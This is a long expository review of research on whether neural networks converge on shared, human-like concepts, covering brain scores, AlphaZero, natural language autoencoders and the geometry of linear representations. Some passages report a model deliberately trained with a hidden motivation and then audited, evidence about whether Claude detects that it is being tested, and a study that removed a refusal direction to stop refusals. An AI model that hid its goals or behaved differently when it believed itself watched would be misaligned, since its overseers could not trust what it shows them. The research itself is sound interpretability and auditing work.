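Researchers test the map from a model's representations to brain responses on parts of the story left out of the fitting. The model's brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and found that 22 used this approach. They asked whether the factors that are supposed to make models converge also make them more like brains.

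Their review generally supports this for models trained on several kinds of input. Models that combine text with images, or video with sound, usually predict brain activity better than models with only one kind of input. Middle layers usually predict it better than final layers, which are more specialised for the model's training task. In one of the studies, by Zada and colleagues, models trained on different languages had similar embeddings up to a rotation, and they could predict brain activity in speakers of another language with little loss.

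The evidence that larger models match the brain better is less clear. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rise with the logarithm of model size. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A wider layer gives the linear map more features to fit with, much as it raises the chance level of some similarity scores. Hosseini and colleagues found that 100 million words of training were enough for nearly the best brain score, so the match seems to require much less text than modern models get. López-Cardona and colleagues still consider the evidence on size favourable overall, but Lin's control makes this one of the weaker parts of their case.

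A model can also get a high brain score and still differ greatly from the brain. Suppose one brain region responds only to whether a sentence mentions a person. Two models that represent this property can both predict the region perfectly, even if each also represents a thousand properties that the other doesn't. Each model may share only that one concept with the region. The score measures how well the brain's activity can be predicted from the model, so it doesn't count anything that the model represents and the brain doesn't.

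In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine image networks with activity in the human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, as people looked at 62 images. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the region's activity well despite their different architectures. This is encouraging evidence of common structure, but it also means that the test can't be used to tell which network is most like a brain.

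Du and colleagues' brain data show how much fitting a map can affect the measured match between models and people. They tested how well dimensions derived from people's choices and from models' choices matched brain recordings of people looking at natural scenes. With RSA, which needs no fitted map, GPT-3.5's dimensions performed about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85%. With a fitted linear map, GPT-3.5's rose to 90% and Gemini's nearly equalled the human ones. Because GPT-3.5 was not trained on images, a separate program had to rate each scene on its dimensions, and some of the match may come from that program.

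*Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from image networks and found that the ones common to many networks were also the most similar to human brain activity. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This is better evidence for a shared core than a high brain score alone, because it connects agreement between networks with agreement between networks and people. It also suggests that these comparisons test only a small part of each network. The remaining dimensions could contain human concepts that fMRI is too coarse to detect, or they could be peculiar to the network.

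### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Similarity scores and brain scores measure resemblance, but a more practical test is whether a person can learn a concept from a network and use it. In 2025, Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human chess player by playing itself, without studying human games.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. The study kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples and that human games did not already explain well. Four chess grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

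Success here means choosing AlphaZero's move more often. This test is demanding in one respect, because the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to new positions. But they could have learned a different rule that led to the same moves. Suppose AlphaZero's concept is about restricting the opponent's pieces, and most of the examples do this by giving up a pawn. A grandmaster could instead learn to consider pawn sacrifices more often. Both rules would succeed until a position required a restriction without a sacrifice.

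Some of the improvement may also come from practice, or from learning to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Comparing the grandmasters with others who study the same number of AlphaZero's moves from unrelated positions would test this. With four participants, the study can show that such teaching is possible but not how often it works. The case is still important because AlphaZero learned by self-play, which rules out the usual explanation that a model has human concepts only because it learned from human data. The filters favour concepts that are easy to teach, so we can't tell how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn this way.

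### Turning activations into text and back

Language models make another kind of exchange possible, since they can describe things in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that trains a model to describe its own activations. It uses three copies of the same language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a text about it. The third, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recover the activation:

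activation → text → reconstructed activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor when the reconstructed activation is close to the original, so nobody needs to know the correct description in advance. In one example, the verbaliser's description of an activation in the middle of a couplet mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written that word as its rhyme. Readers can check such a description against the rhyme the model goes on to write.

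Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct description. If the verbaliser writes "rabbit" whenever the activation represents a carrot, and the reconstructor turns "rabbit" back into the activation for a carrot, the reconstruction is perfect but the text misleads readers. The cycle requirement in vec2vec has the same weakness. Starting from models that already use "rabbit" in its ordinary sense makes such a private code less likely but doesn't rule it out. A stricter check would be to change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, put the new reconstruction into the model, and see whether the rhyme changes to match.

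Descriptions can also contain false details. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a conversation in which it did not occur. A reader can catch this error by checking the conversation, but has no such record for checking a claim about what the model was thinking. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them with other methods.

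The most useful evidence comes from a test with a known answer. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator then had to discover the motivation without access to the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other tools for examining the model. The descriptions therefore contained relevant information, although the investigator still failed most of the time.

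Anthropic's findings about whether Claude suspects that it is being tested are harder to assess. The descriptions showed signs of such suspicion in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. The verbaliser must therefore be picking up some difference in the activations, but that difference may only reflect the recognisable format of benchmark problems. An activation that only represents "neatly specified programming exercise" could lead the verbaliser to write that the situation looks artificial, and the reconstructor could still recover the activation from that description. To find out whether the model has the concept of being tested, researchers would need real tasks in benchmark format and tests that look like real tasks.

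### Do concepts tied to the senses travel less well?

Wentworth and Lorell used the theory of natural latents to predict that nouns should translate better than adjectives, because many adjectives depend on human senses. Du and colleagues' results seem to clearly support this prediction, since animals and food matched while "red" and "tubular" did not. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction more directly in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by comparing people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words.

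The ratings covered seven general properties, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, six senses, and movement with five parts of the body. For example, people had rated how strongly they experience a flower by smelling it or by using their hands. Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows for how many properties they found no evidence of such a shortfall:

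| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General properties (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern supports the prediction, and it held after Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete each word was. They suggest that movement may be especially difficult because people seldom describe it in detail or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body.

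GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for properties that correlate with vision in people's ratings, and the strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variation in improvement. It explained 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But the models in each pair differ in more than their access to images. GPT-3.5's agreement with people on taste was 2.79 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. GPT-4 is unlikely to have learned that much about taste from images, so better learning from text probably explains some of the improvement.

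Other results suggest that text contains more information about the senses than one might expect. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* asked GPT models to judge how similar stimuli such as colours and sounds are. Their answers correlated with people's in all six modalities, and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral on which people arrange musical pitches. Training GPT-4 on images as well as text did not necessarily give it an advantage in vision.

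These tests only require models to predict human judgements, which is easier than having human sensations. People write about which colours look alike, and researchers publish word ratings that may be in the models' training data. A model could learn that people find orange closer to red than to blue and never use this information when comparing objects. That would reconcile the colour wheel result with the missing "red" dimension in GPT-3.5.

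Models that receive images still have unusual gaps. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* found that people and GPT-4o gave the same answer for 47% of triplets when judging the similarity of materials, where chance is 33%. Katherine Storrs and her colleagues gave commercial models clinical vision tests and found them excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines, according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026).

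People and models therefore match best on which objects belong to the same familiar category, especially for animals and food. They match less well on typicality within a category, properties tied to movement, and how they use colour, shape and material to compare objects. This broadly agrees with the prediction, but vision networks are an important exception. They rely on visual properties more than people do and have most trouble with abstract relations between categories, such as what a lizard has in common with a horse. A concept tied to a sense is not at a disadvantage if the model's input includes that sense. The information available to a model and the features its training rewards it for using seem to matter more than whether a word is a noun or an adjective.

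Human concepts don't divide neatly into nouns and adjectives either. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) reproduces a list of 66 human dimensions that includes "wood-related or brown", "paper-related or flat", and "tools or elongated". Most wooden things in the collection are presumably brown, so we can't tell from people's choices whether they were thinking of the material or the colour. Testing which of the two a model shares with people would require including objects that have only one of these properties, such as white-painted wooden chairs and brown leather shoes.

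## Which concept structures survive translation

The structures that might be concepts in a network differ in how much change they can survive in translation. We can test each against four kinds of map: reordering the neurons, rotating the space, multiplying by any invertible matrix, and bending the space smoothly and reversibly. All four matter in practice. Text embedding models differ by something close to a rotation, but the last hidden layers of two models with identical predictions can differ by any invertible matrix, and the theory of natural latents doesn't rule out a bend.

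### Stretching two directions

Suppose a network represents the difference between male and female by the vector (1, 1), and the difference between English and French by (1, −1). These vectors are perpendicular. In a second network, the first neuron's activations are twice as large, so the translation is A = diag(2, 1), the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is

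(2×2 − 1×1) / (√5 × √5) = 3/5 = 0.6.

The angle has shrunk from 90° to 53°, yet the two networks can still compute exactly the same function, because even a ReLU layer allows this kind of rescaling. We therefore can't infer with certainty what a network does from the angle between two directions in such a layer.

Other properties survive any invertible matrix. Parallel lines stay parallel, because A(p + v) = Ap + Av. Adding v at any point in the first network corresponds to adding Av in the second, whatever the starting point p. Points in between stay in between, because

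A((1 − t)p + tq) = (1 − t)Ap + tAq.

A convex region, which contains every point between any two of its members, therefore stays convex. Flat boundaries between categories survive too. If a probe reads a concept from activations h as w·h, the same reading in the second network is

w·h = (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A.

Under this formula, a probe and a steering vector translate differently. Suppose both are (1, 1) in the first network. The probe becomes (0.5, 1) and the steering vector becomes (2, 1), so they are now 37° apart. The probe's reading stays the same: h = (3, 1) becomes (6, 1), and the translated probe gives 0.5×6 + 1×1 = 4, as before. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out that researchers often treat probes and steering vectors as interchangeable because both are lists of the same length. They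 prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into steering vectors works in every coordinate system, so one first has to choose a way of measuring angles and lengths.

Translation changes the angle between the two concepts, but not how much changing one affects the reading of the other. In the first network, the dot product of the gender probe (1, 1) and the language vector (1, −1) is 0. In the second, the probe is (0.5, 1) and the language vector is (2, −1), and their dot product is also 0. Changing the language therefore doesn't change the gender reading in either network.

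Removing a concept is less portable than adding one. If we add (1, 1) to h = (3, 1) and translate the result, we get (8, 2), which is also what we get by adding (2, 1) to the translated activations (6, 1). But researchers usually remove a direction by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. Removing (1, 1) this way in the first network turns (3, 1) into (1, −1), which translates to (2, −1), while removing (2, 1) in the second network turns (6, 1) into (0.8, −1.6). Yao and colleagues note that Arditi and colleagues' study of refusal used one vector in both ways, adding it at full length to make a model refuse and removing its direction to stop refusals. Both worked, but they support different claims about what the model contains.

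### Directions in a language model

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions. In the first, the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". In the second, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the third, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

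A concept here is anything that can vary while the rest of the output stays the same. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, because one word can't be both French and Russian.

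The three versions are connected in a model's last layer. Suppose the differences between the unembeddings of "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and so on are positive multiples of one vector u. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then αf(x)·u for some positive number α, where f(x) is the embedding of the input x. The same u therefore works as a probe for every pair. A steering vector for gender must have a positive dot product with u and a dot product of zero with the corresponding vector of every separable concept, such as language. Adding it to f(x) raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" without affecting those of "roi" against "king".

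Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including plurals, verb forms, countries' capitals and translations between languages. They estimated each concept's direction from all but one of its word pairs and checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the concept's pairs aligned with the estimated direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, which isn't surprising, since the difference between a page and a book has little in common with the difference between a wing and a bird.

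The directions also worked as probes and steering vectors. A French–Spanish direction calculated from single words separated French from Spanish Wikipedia texts, while the male–female direction did not. As the researchers added more of the gender vector after "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

These results concern the last layer, where the model's output formula favours directions, but there is also some evidence from inside models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work by Marks and Tegmark in which one linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones across several topics. Huang and colleagues moved steering vectors, which are also directions, between models, and one matrix carried several of them. Many concepts therefore probably have a translatable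 direction, although nobody has shown that all of them do.

### Letting the vocabulary set the angles

Angles are useful for judging whether two concepts are related, so Park and colleagues looked for a way of measuring them that does not depend on arbitrary coordinates. They replace the ordinary dot product of u and v with

uᵀMv,

and choose the matrix M so that causally separable concepts come out perpendicular. They call this a causal inner product. In practice they set M to the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, which records how widely the words of the vocabulary spread in each direction.

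Suppose the vectors in the stretched example are differences between unembeddings, and the first network's word unembeddings vary equally in all directions, with a covariance matrix of diag(1, 1). The stretch changes the covariance matrix to diag(4, 1), whose inverse is M = diag(1/4, 1). The inner product of (2, 1) and (2, −1) under M is (2×2)/4 − 1×1 = 0, so gender and language are perpendicular again.

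This works for any invertible matrix. If C is the first network's covariance matrix, the second network's is ACAᵀ, and

(Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀC⁻¹v.

If two models have the same vocabulary and their unembeddings differ only by an invertible matrix, every angle measured in this way is therefore the same in both. Angles can then be compared across models even when translation would change them, because each model's angles are measured with a metric derived from that model.

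It is less certain whether these angles mean anything, because requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular doesn't determine M. In a space of d dimensions, it leaves d numbers free. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they use the simplest option.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious objection: it reports finding the same perpendicular directions almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and dividing out the covariance also tends to make directions perpendicular. An inner product near zero is therefore weak evidence that the model treats two concepts as independent.

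The clearly nonzero products are more informative. Park and colleagues found that the verb concepts were related to one another, as were the language pairs. The direction for capital letters was related to every language pair except French–Spanish. They suggest this exception arises because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises all nouns. A random arrangement would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

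### Sparse codes and the search for them

An SAE describes activations as h = Dz + b, where D is the dictionary, z is the list of feature activations and b is a constant shift. If we multiply by A, we get

Ah = (AD)z + Ab.

The second network therefore has a dictionary AD that describes its activations with the same z. A feature that is active with strength 3 in the first network has strength 3 in the second, and inactive features stay inactive. Rescaling the columns of AD to length one changes each feature's strengths by a fixed factor, but the same features are active on the same inputs. Chen and colleagues relied on this when they transferred SAEs between models.

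A newly trained SAE may not find this dictionary, because training measures errors in the stretched space. Suppose two concepts occur equally often but never together. When active, the first adds (0, 3) to the activations and the second adds (2, 0). An SAE with room for only one feature must omit one of them. Omitting the first gives a squared error of 9 each time it occurs, and omitting the second gives 4, so the SAE keeps the first. After the stretch, the vectors are (0, 3) and (4, 0) and the errors are 9 and 16, so a new SAE keeps the second.

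Yao and colleagues show that only rotations, reflections and shifts always preserve the reconstruction error. Even these transformations don't guarantee that training will find the same features again, since two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model can learn different features. Networks can therefore share a sparse code, but the features a particular SAE finds depend partly on the coordinates and the training run, so different research groups could find different features in two networks that share every concept.

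### Regions and the meeting of minds

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed that concepts are regions in spaces whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, loudness or sweetness. Natural concepts, in his view, are convex regions, so if two shades are both red, every shade between them is red too. This helps explain how people learn words from few examples, since a learner who has seen two reds can infer that the shades between them are also red.

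Gärdenfors and Massimo Warglien also used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to argue that convexity helps speakers agree on a meaning. Suppose Alice describes something, Bob replies according to how he understood her, and Alice adjusts what she had in mind. One round turns each possible meaning x in a region into a meaning f(x) in the same region. If the region is convex, has a finite size and includes its own edge, and if small changes in x cause only small changes in f(x), then at least one meaning satisfies f(x) = x, so another round leaves it unchanged. A ring-shaped region may have no such meaning, because a round could move every meaning 10° around the ring.

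The theorem guarantees that such a meaning exists, but not that a conversation will reach it or that there is only one. The guarantee also doesn't strictly require convexity. It holds for any region that can be smoothly deformed into a convex one, so a banana-shaped concept would work just as well for Alice and Bob. The argument is therefore stronger evidence that concepts lack holes than that they are convex.

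An invertible matrix preserves convexity, but a nonlinear map can destroy it. Consider the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). Suppose (−1, 0) and (1, 0) belong to a category and (0, 1) doesn't. The line y = ½ separates the members from the non-member. The map moves the members to (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but leaves the non-member at (0, 1), midway between them. Any convex region that contains both members must then contain the non-member too, and no straight line can separate the two members from it.

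The architecture of a classifier makes every category it can output a convex region in the last layer, whatever the network has learned. The network assigns label y wherever the score h·g(y) is at least as high as every other label's score. Each comparison with another label divides the space in two along a flat boundary, and the overlap of the resulting half-spaces is convex. Earlier layers are a better test because the architecture doesn't guarantee convexity there. Tětková and colleagues measured convexity through the layers of networks for images, text, sound and other data, and found that approximate convexity is widespread.

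Park et al. (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory of directions to categories. Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, so there is no pair of words whose difference gives a direction. Park et al. represent such a concept as a vector with a definite length. They represent a set of alternatives, such as kinds of animal, as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each alternative. They tested this on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy.

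Golechha and colleagues object that these shapes, too, occur practically everywhere. One reason is that any four points that don't lie in a plane form a tetrahedron, and four random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never lie in a plane. Finding a polytope is therefore poor evidence that a model has organised a category. Showing that vectors inside the shape behave like mixtures of its corners would be more informative.

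### Days of the week

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. The latitude and longitude of a place might be reducible, since each could vary without the other. A circle is not reducible, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position.

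"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looks for multidimensional features by grouping the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilding the activations from one group at a time and examining their shape. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in a circle, in order. Other groups formed ordered circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

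They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The table shows how many answers were correct:

| Model | Days (49 questions) | Months (144 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Researchers trained a probe on Mistral and Llama activations to read a position on the circle that represents the days of the week. They then moved the position from one day to another and replaced everything else in the layer with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and the angle determined which day the model used. The circle is also continuous, with "very early on Tuesday" lying towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" towards Wednesday.

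This is strong evidence that two separately trained models use a two-dimensional concept. GPT-2 also has circles, but it scores about as well as guessing, which would give 7 and 12 correct answers, so it evidently doesn't use them for this task. Models can therefore share a shape without using it in the same way.

Under this definition, stretching a representation can change whether a feature counts as reducible, just as it can change angles. Suppose two independent quantities vary along (1, 1) and (1, −1). A rotation can separate them. After the stretch, which doubles the first coordinate, they vary along (2, 1) and (2, −1). These directions are not perpendicular, so no rotation can separate the quantities. The same information would count as two features in one network and a single irreducible feature in the other. Allowing any invertible matrix in place of a rotation would solve this,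 and the circles would still count as irreducible, because no matrix turns a circle into two independent quantities.

The stretch turns the circle of days into an oval. On a circle of radius 1 with Monday at 0°, Tuesday is equally far from Monday and Wednesday. After the stretch, Tuesday is 1.09 from Monday, 1.56 from Sunday and 1.70 from Wednesday, so it is now nearer to Sunday than to Wednesday. But the days are still in the right order around the oval. A smooth bend also preserves this order, because it can't cut the loop or make it cross itself. A curved surface can therefore survive more kinds of translation than a direction can, provided that the concept depends on the order of points along the surface and not on the distances between them.

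Engels and colleagues point out that each circle lies in a flat plane, so a linear map can translate these curved features too. They reject only the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. One could test translation by fitting a linear map between Mistral and Llama on text that mentions no days, then checking whether it places Mistral's representation of Tuesday between Llama's representations of Monday and Wednesday.

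It is unclear how common such features are. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on a measure of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-ranking groups are concepts they couldn't interpret or artefacts of the method. They also mention a U-shaped arrangement of numbers that Hanna and colleagues found in GPT-2, which did not affect the model's answers. In 2025, Modell and colleagues formally defined curved feature surfaces and studied how they arise in language models. Because an SAE can split one such surface into many small features, a count of single SAE features would miss most curved surfaces.

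### Neighbours and latent variables

The Tuesday example shows that an invertible matrix can change a concept's nearest neighbours. In practice, neighbours often survive translation, at least at a coarse level, and You and colleagues found that they match across networks far more than distances do. The real differences between networks must therefore be milder than those an arbitrary invertible matrix could produce. These measurements make relations between concepts a good candidate for what survives translation, although the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee it.

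Natural latents, at the other extreme, survive every reversible map, so they are the safest candidate but the least informative about encoding. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a second line of research that would supply that information. It would involve training networks with different architectures on different data from the physical world, and looking for regularities in how they represent it. Wentworth and Lorell want to learn how networks encode structure before knowing what that structure is, a problem they describe as wide open.

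The table shows which maps are certain to preserve each candidate's defining property:

| Candidate and defining property | Reordering | Rotation | Any invertible matrix | Smooth bend | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron: the value of one unit | Yes | No | No | No | Some matches, but few in language models |
| Linear direction: the same shift from any starting point | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Well supported for many concepts |
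| Angle between two directions | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only roughly shared, unless the vocabulary sets the scale |
| SAE feature: one entry of a sparse code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The code translates, but a new SAE may not find it |
| Convex region: everything between two members is a member | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Plausible, but partly a result of the architecture |
| Curved surface: the order of points along it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Well supported for a few concepts |
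| Pattern of relations: which items are neighbours | Yes | Yes | No | No | Shared in practice, mainly at a coarse level |
| Natural latent: which variables determine it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Translatable in theory, but no particular encoding |

### How much elimination can do

If the representations of two networks can differ by an arbitrary invertible matrix, a shared concept can't in general be a single neuron or depend on ordinary angles. It could still be a direction, a sparse code, a convex region or a curved surface. The matrix maps each of these to another of the same kind, so successful translation isn't evidence for one over the others.

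These accounts of concepts may be compatible. A model that places the days of the week on a circle represents them as a curve, and the two axes of the circle's plane are linear directions. An SAE with seven features could give each day its own feature, and a flat boundary could separate Saturday and Sunday into a convex region for "weekend". The day is also a latent variable that explains which shops are open. All these descriptions are correct and survive translation. To choose between them, we need to know which one the model's later layers use, and only interventions like those of Engels and colleagues can show that.

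More flexible translations make the test weaker still. If the first network's activations contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph, a powerful translator could reconstruct it and then run a copy of the second network on the result. This would produce exactly the right activations for almost any pair of networks, even on new photographs. Testing on new inputs therefore can't compensate for an overly flexible translator. The success of a small linear map is much more informative.

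Yao and colleagues conclude that the Platonic representation hypothesis can't be assessed without specifying which differences between representations count. Ignoring any difference that an invertible matrix can remove can make agreement trivial, as Kornblith and colleagues had objected, while models with different widths and objectives generally can't match if their distances must be exactly equal. Yao and colleagues suggest judging the strength of a claim by the largest set of coordinate changes under which it remains true. This standard is sensible, but it measures generality, not usefulness. Natural latents do best by it, but they don't show where in a network to look.

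The right set of changes also depends on the part of the network. In a transformer's attention, each word has a query and a key, and the dot product of one word's query and another's key determines how much the first word attends to the second. Doubling one entry of every query and halving the same entry of every key leaves the output unchanged but changes the angles between keys. Many current models rotate queries and keys according to word position, which allows fewer such changes, but the remaining ones can still alter the angles. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys with high cosine similarity to others. It could discard different words in two networks with identical outputs. A concept defined by angles between keys would be a product of one training run, unless someone showed that other runs produce the same angles.

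### Whose concepts they are

Even a structure that survives every translation between current models might not be common to all minds. In a February 2026 post, *An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality*, Stakenborg accepts that networks converge but disputes what they converge on. She notes that photographs and texts reflect human choices, and that cameras record the wavelengths human eyes can see. She therefore expects models to share the concepts of the human-scale world, but thinks a model trained only on quantum simulations or the large-scale structure of the universe might have concepts that don't correspond to ours.

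She also suspects that researchers overestimate the agreement between models because they notice the features that look familiar. An edge detector is easy to recognise in two image networks, but a neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs is harder to match, and researchers may set it aside as noise. Edge detectors are also close to the mathematically best way to encode small patches of an image, so agreement on them doesn't imply agreement on concepts such as dogs or trees.

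Defenders can reply that the problem is narrow data, and that a model trained on photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together would have to find what they have in common. Stakenborg takes this reply seriously but raises two objections. First, all these datasets come from human instruments and reflect human choices about what to measure. Second, physical theories for different scales don't always fit together smoothly. As the wavelength of light shrinks towards zero, wave optics doesn't simply turn into ray optics. Bright patterns appear where the rays focus, and neither theory explains them well without the other. Learned representations might fit together just as badly.

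The second answer is weaker than the first. Physicists move between theories all the time, and a single model could likewise have concepts for both waves and rays. Interoperability requires matching concepts, but it doesn't require a unified picture of the world.

Stakenborg's other main target is the claim that nature determines the right variables for a gas. Defining entropy requires dividing the gas's possible states into cells of arbitrary size and counting the cells. Halving every cell doubles the count, which only adds a constant to the entropy. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so the constant doesn't affect it. Defenders of the claim can say that temperature is the same for everyone who uses equal cells, whatever their size, but this doesn't rule out that some observer could benefit from grouping the states very differently.

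A commenter on the post gave some experimental evidence against the idea that shared data explains everything. They trained networks to learn which items occur close together in time. Shuffling the order removed 95% of the signal, so the networks had learned something from the sequence itself. The method worked on both text and gene expression. The report is informal and gives few details, and success in two fields doesn't show that their concepts match. The commenter also found that the same network design learned something transferable when it had too much data to memorise, but not when it could memorise the data. This fits Stakenborg's view that convergence isn't automatic.

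AlphaZero supports a stronger reply, because grandmasters could apparently learn its concepts even though it had never studied human games. However, people did invent the rules of chess. Defenders can also make the more modest claim that if models share human concepts because they learned from human data, those concepts are still interoperable as long as developers keep using such data. Stakenborg agrees that this would be useful but stresses that it depends on how people train models and could change.

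Her post is an argument and doesn't measure how many concepts a model has that nobody else shares. A comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update* suggests what such a concept might be like. Nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C. A simulation gives the right answer, but the explanation involves too many interacting molecules for a person to follow, so textbooks don't give one. A model that could keep track of more interactions might have a compact concept for whatever makes the difference. Comparing that model with people or smaller models would not reveal the concept's structure, because they would have no matching concept.
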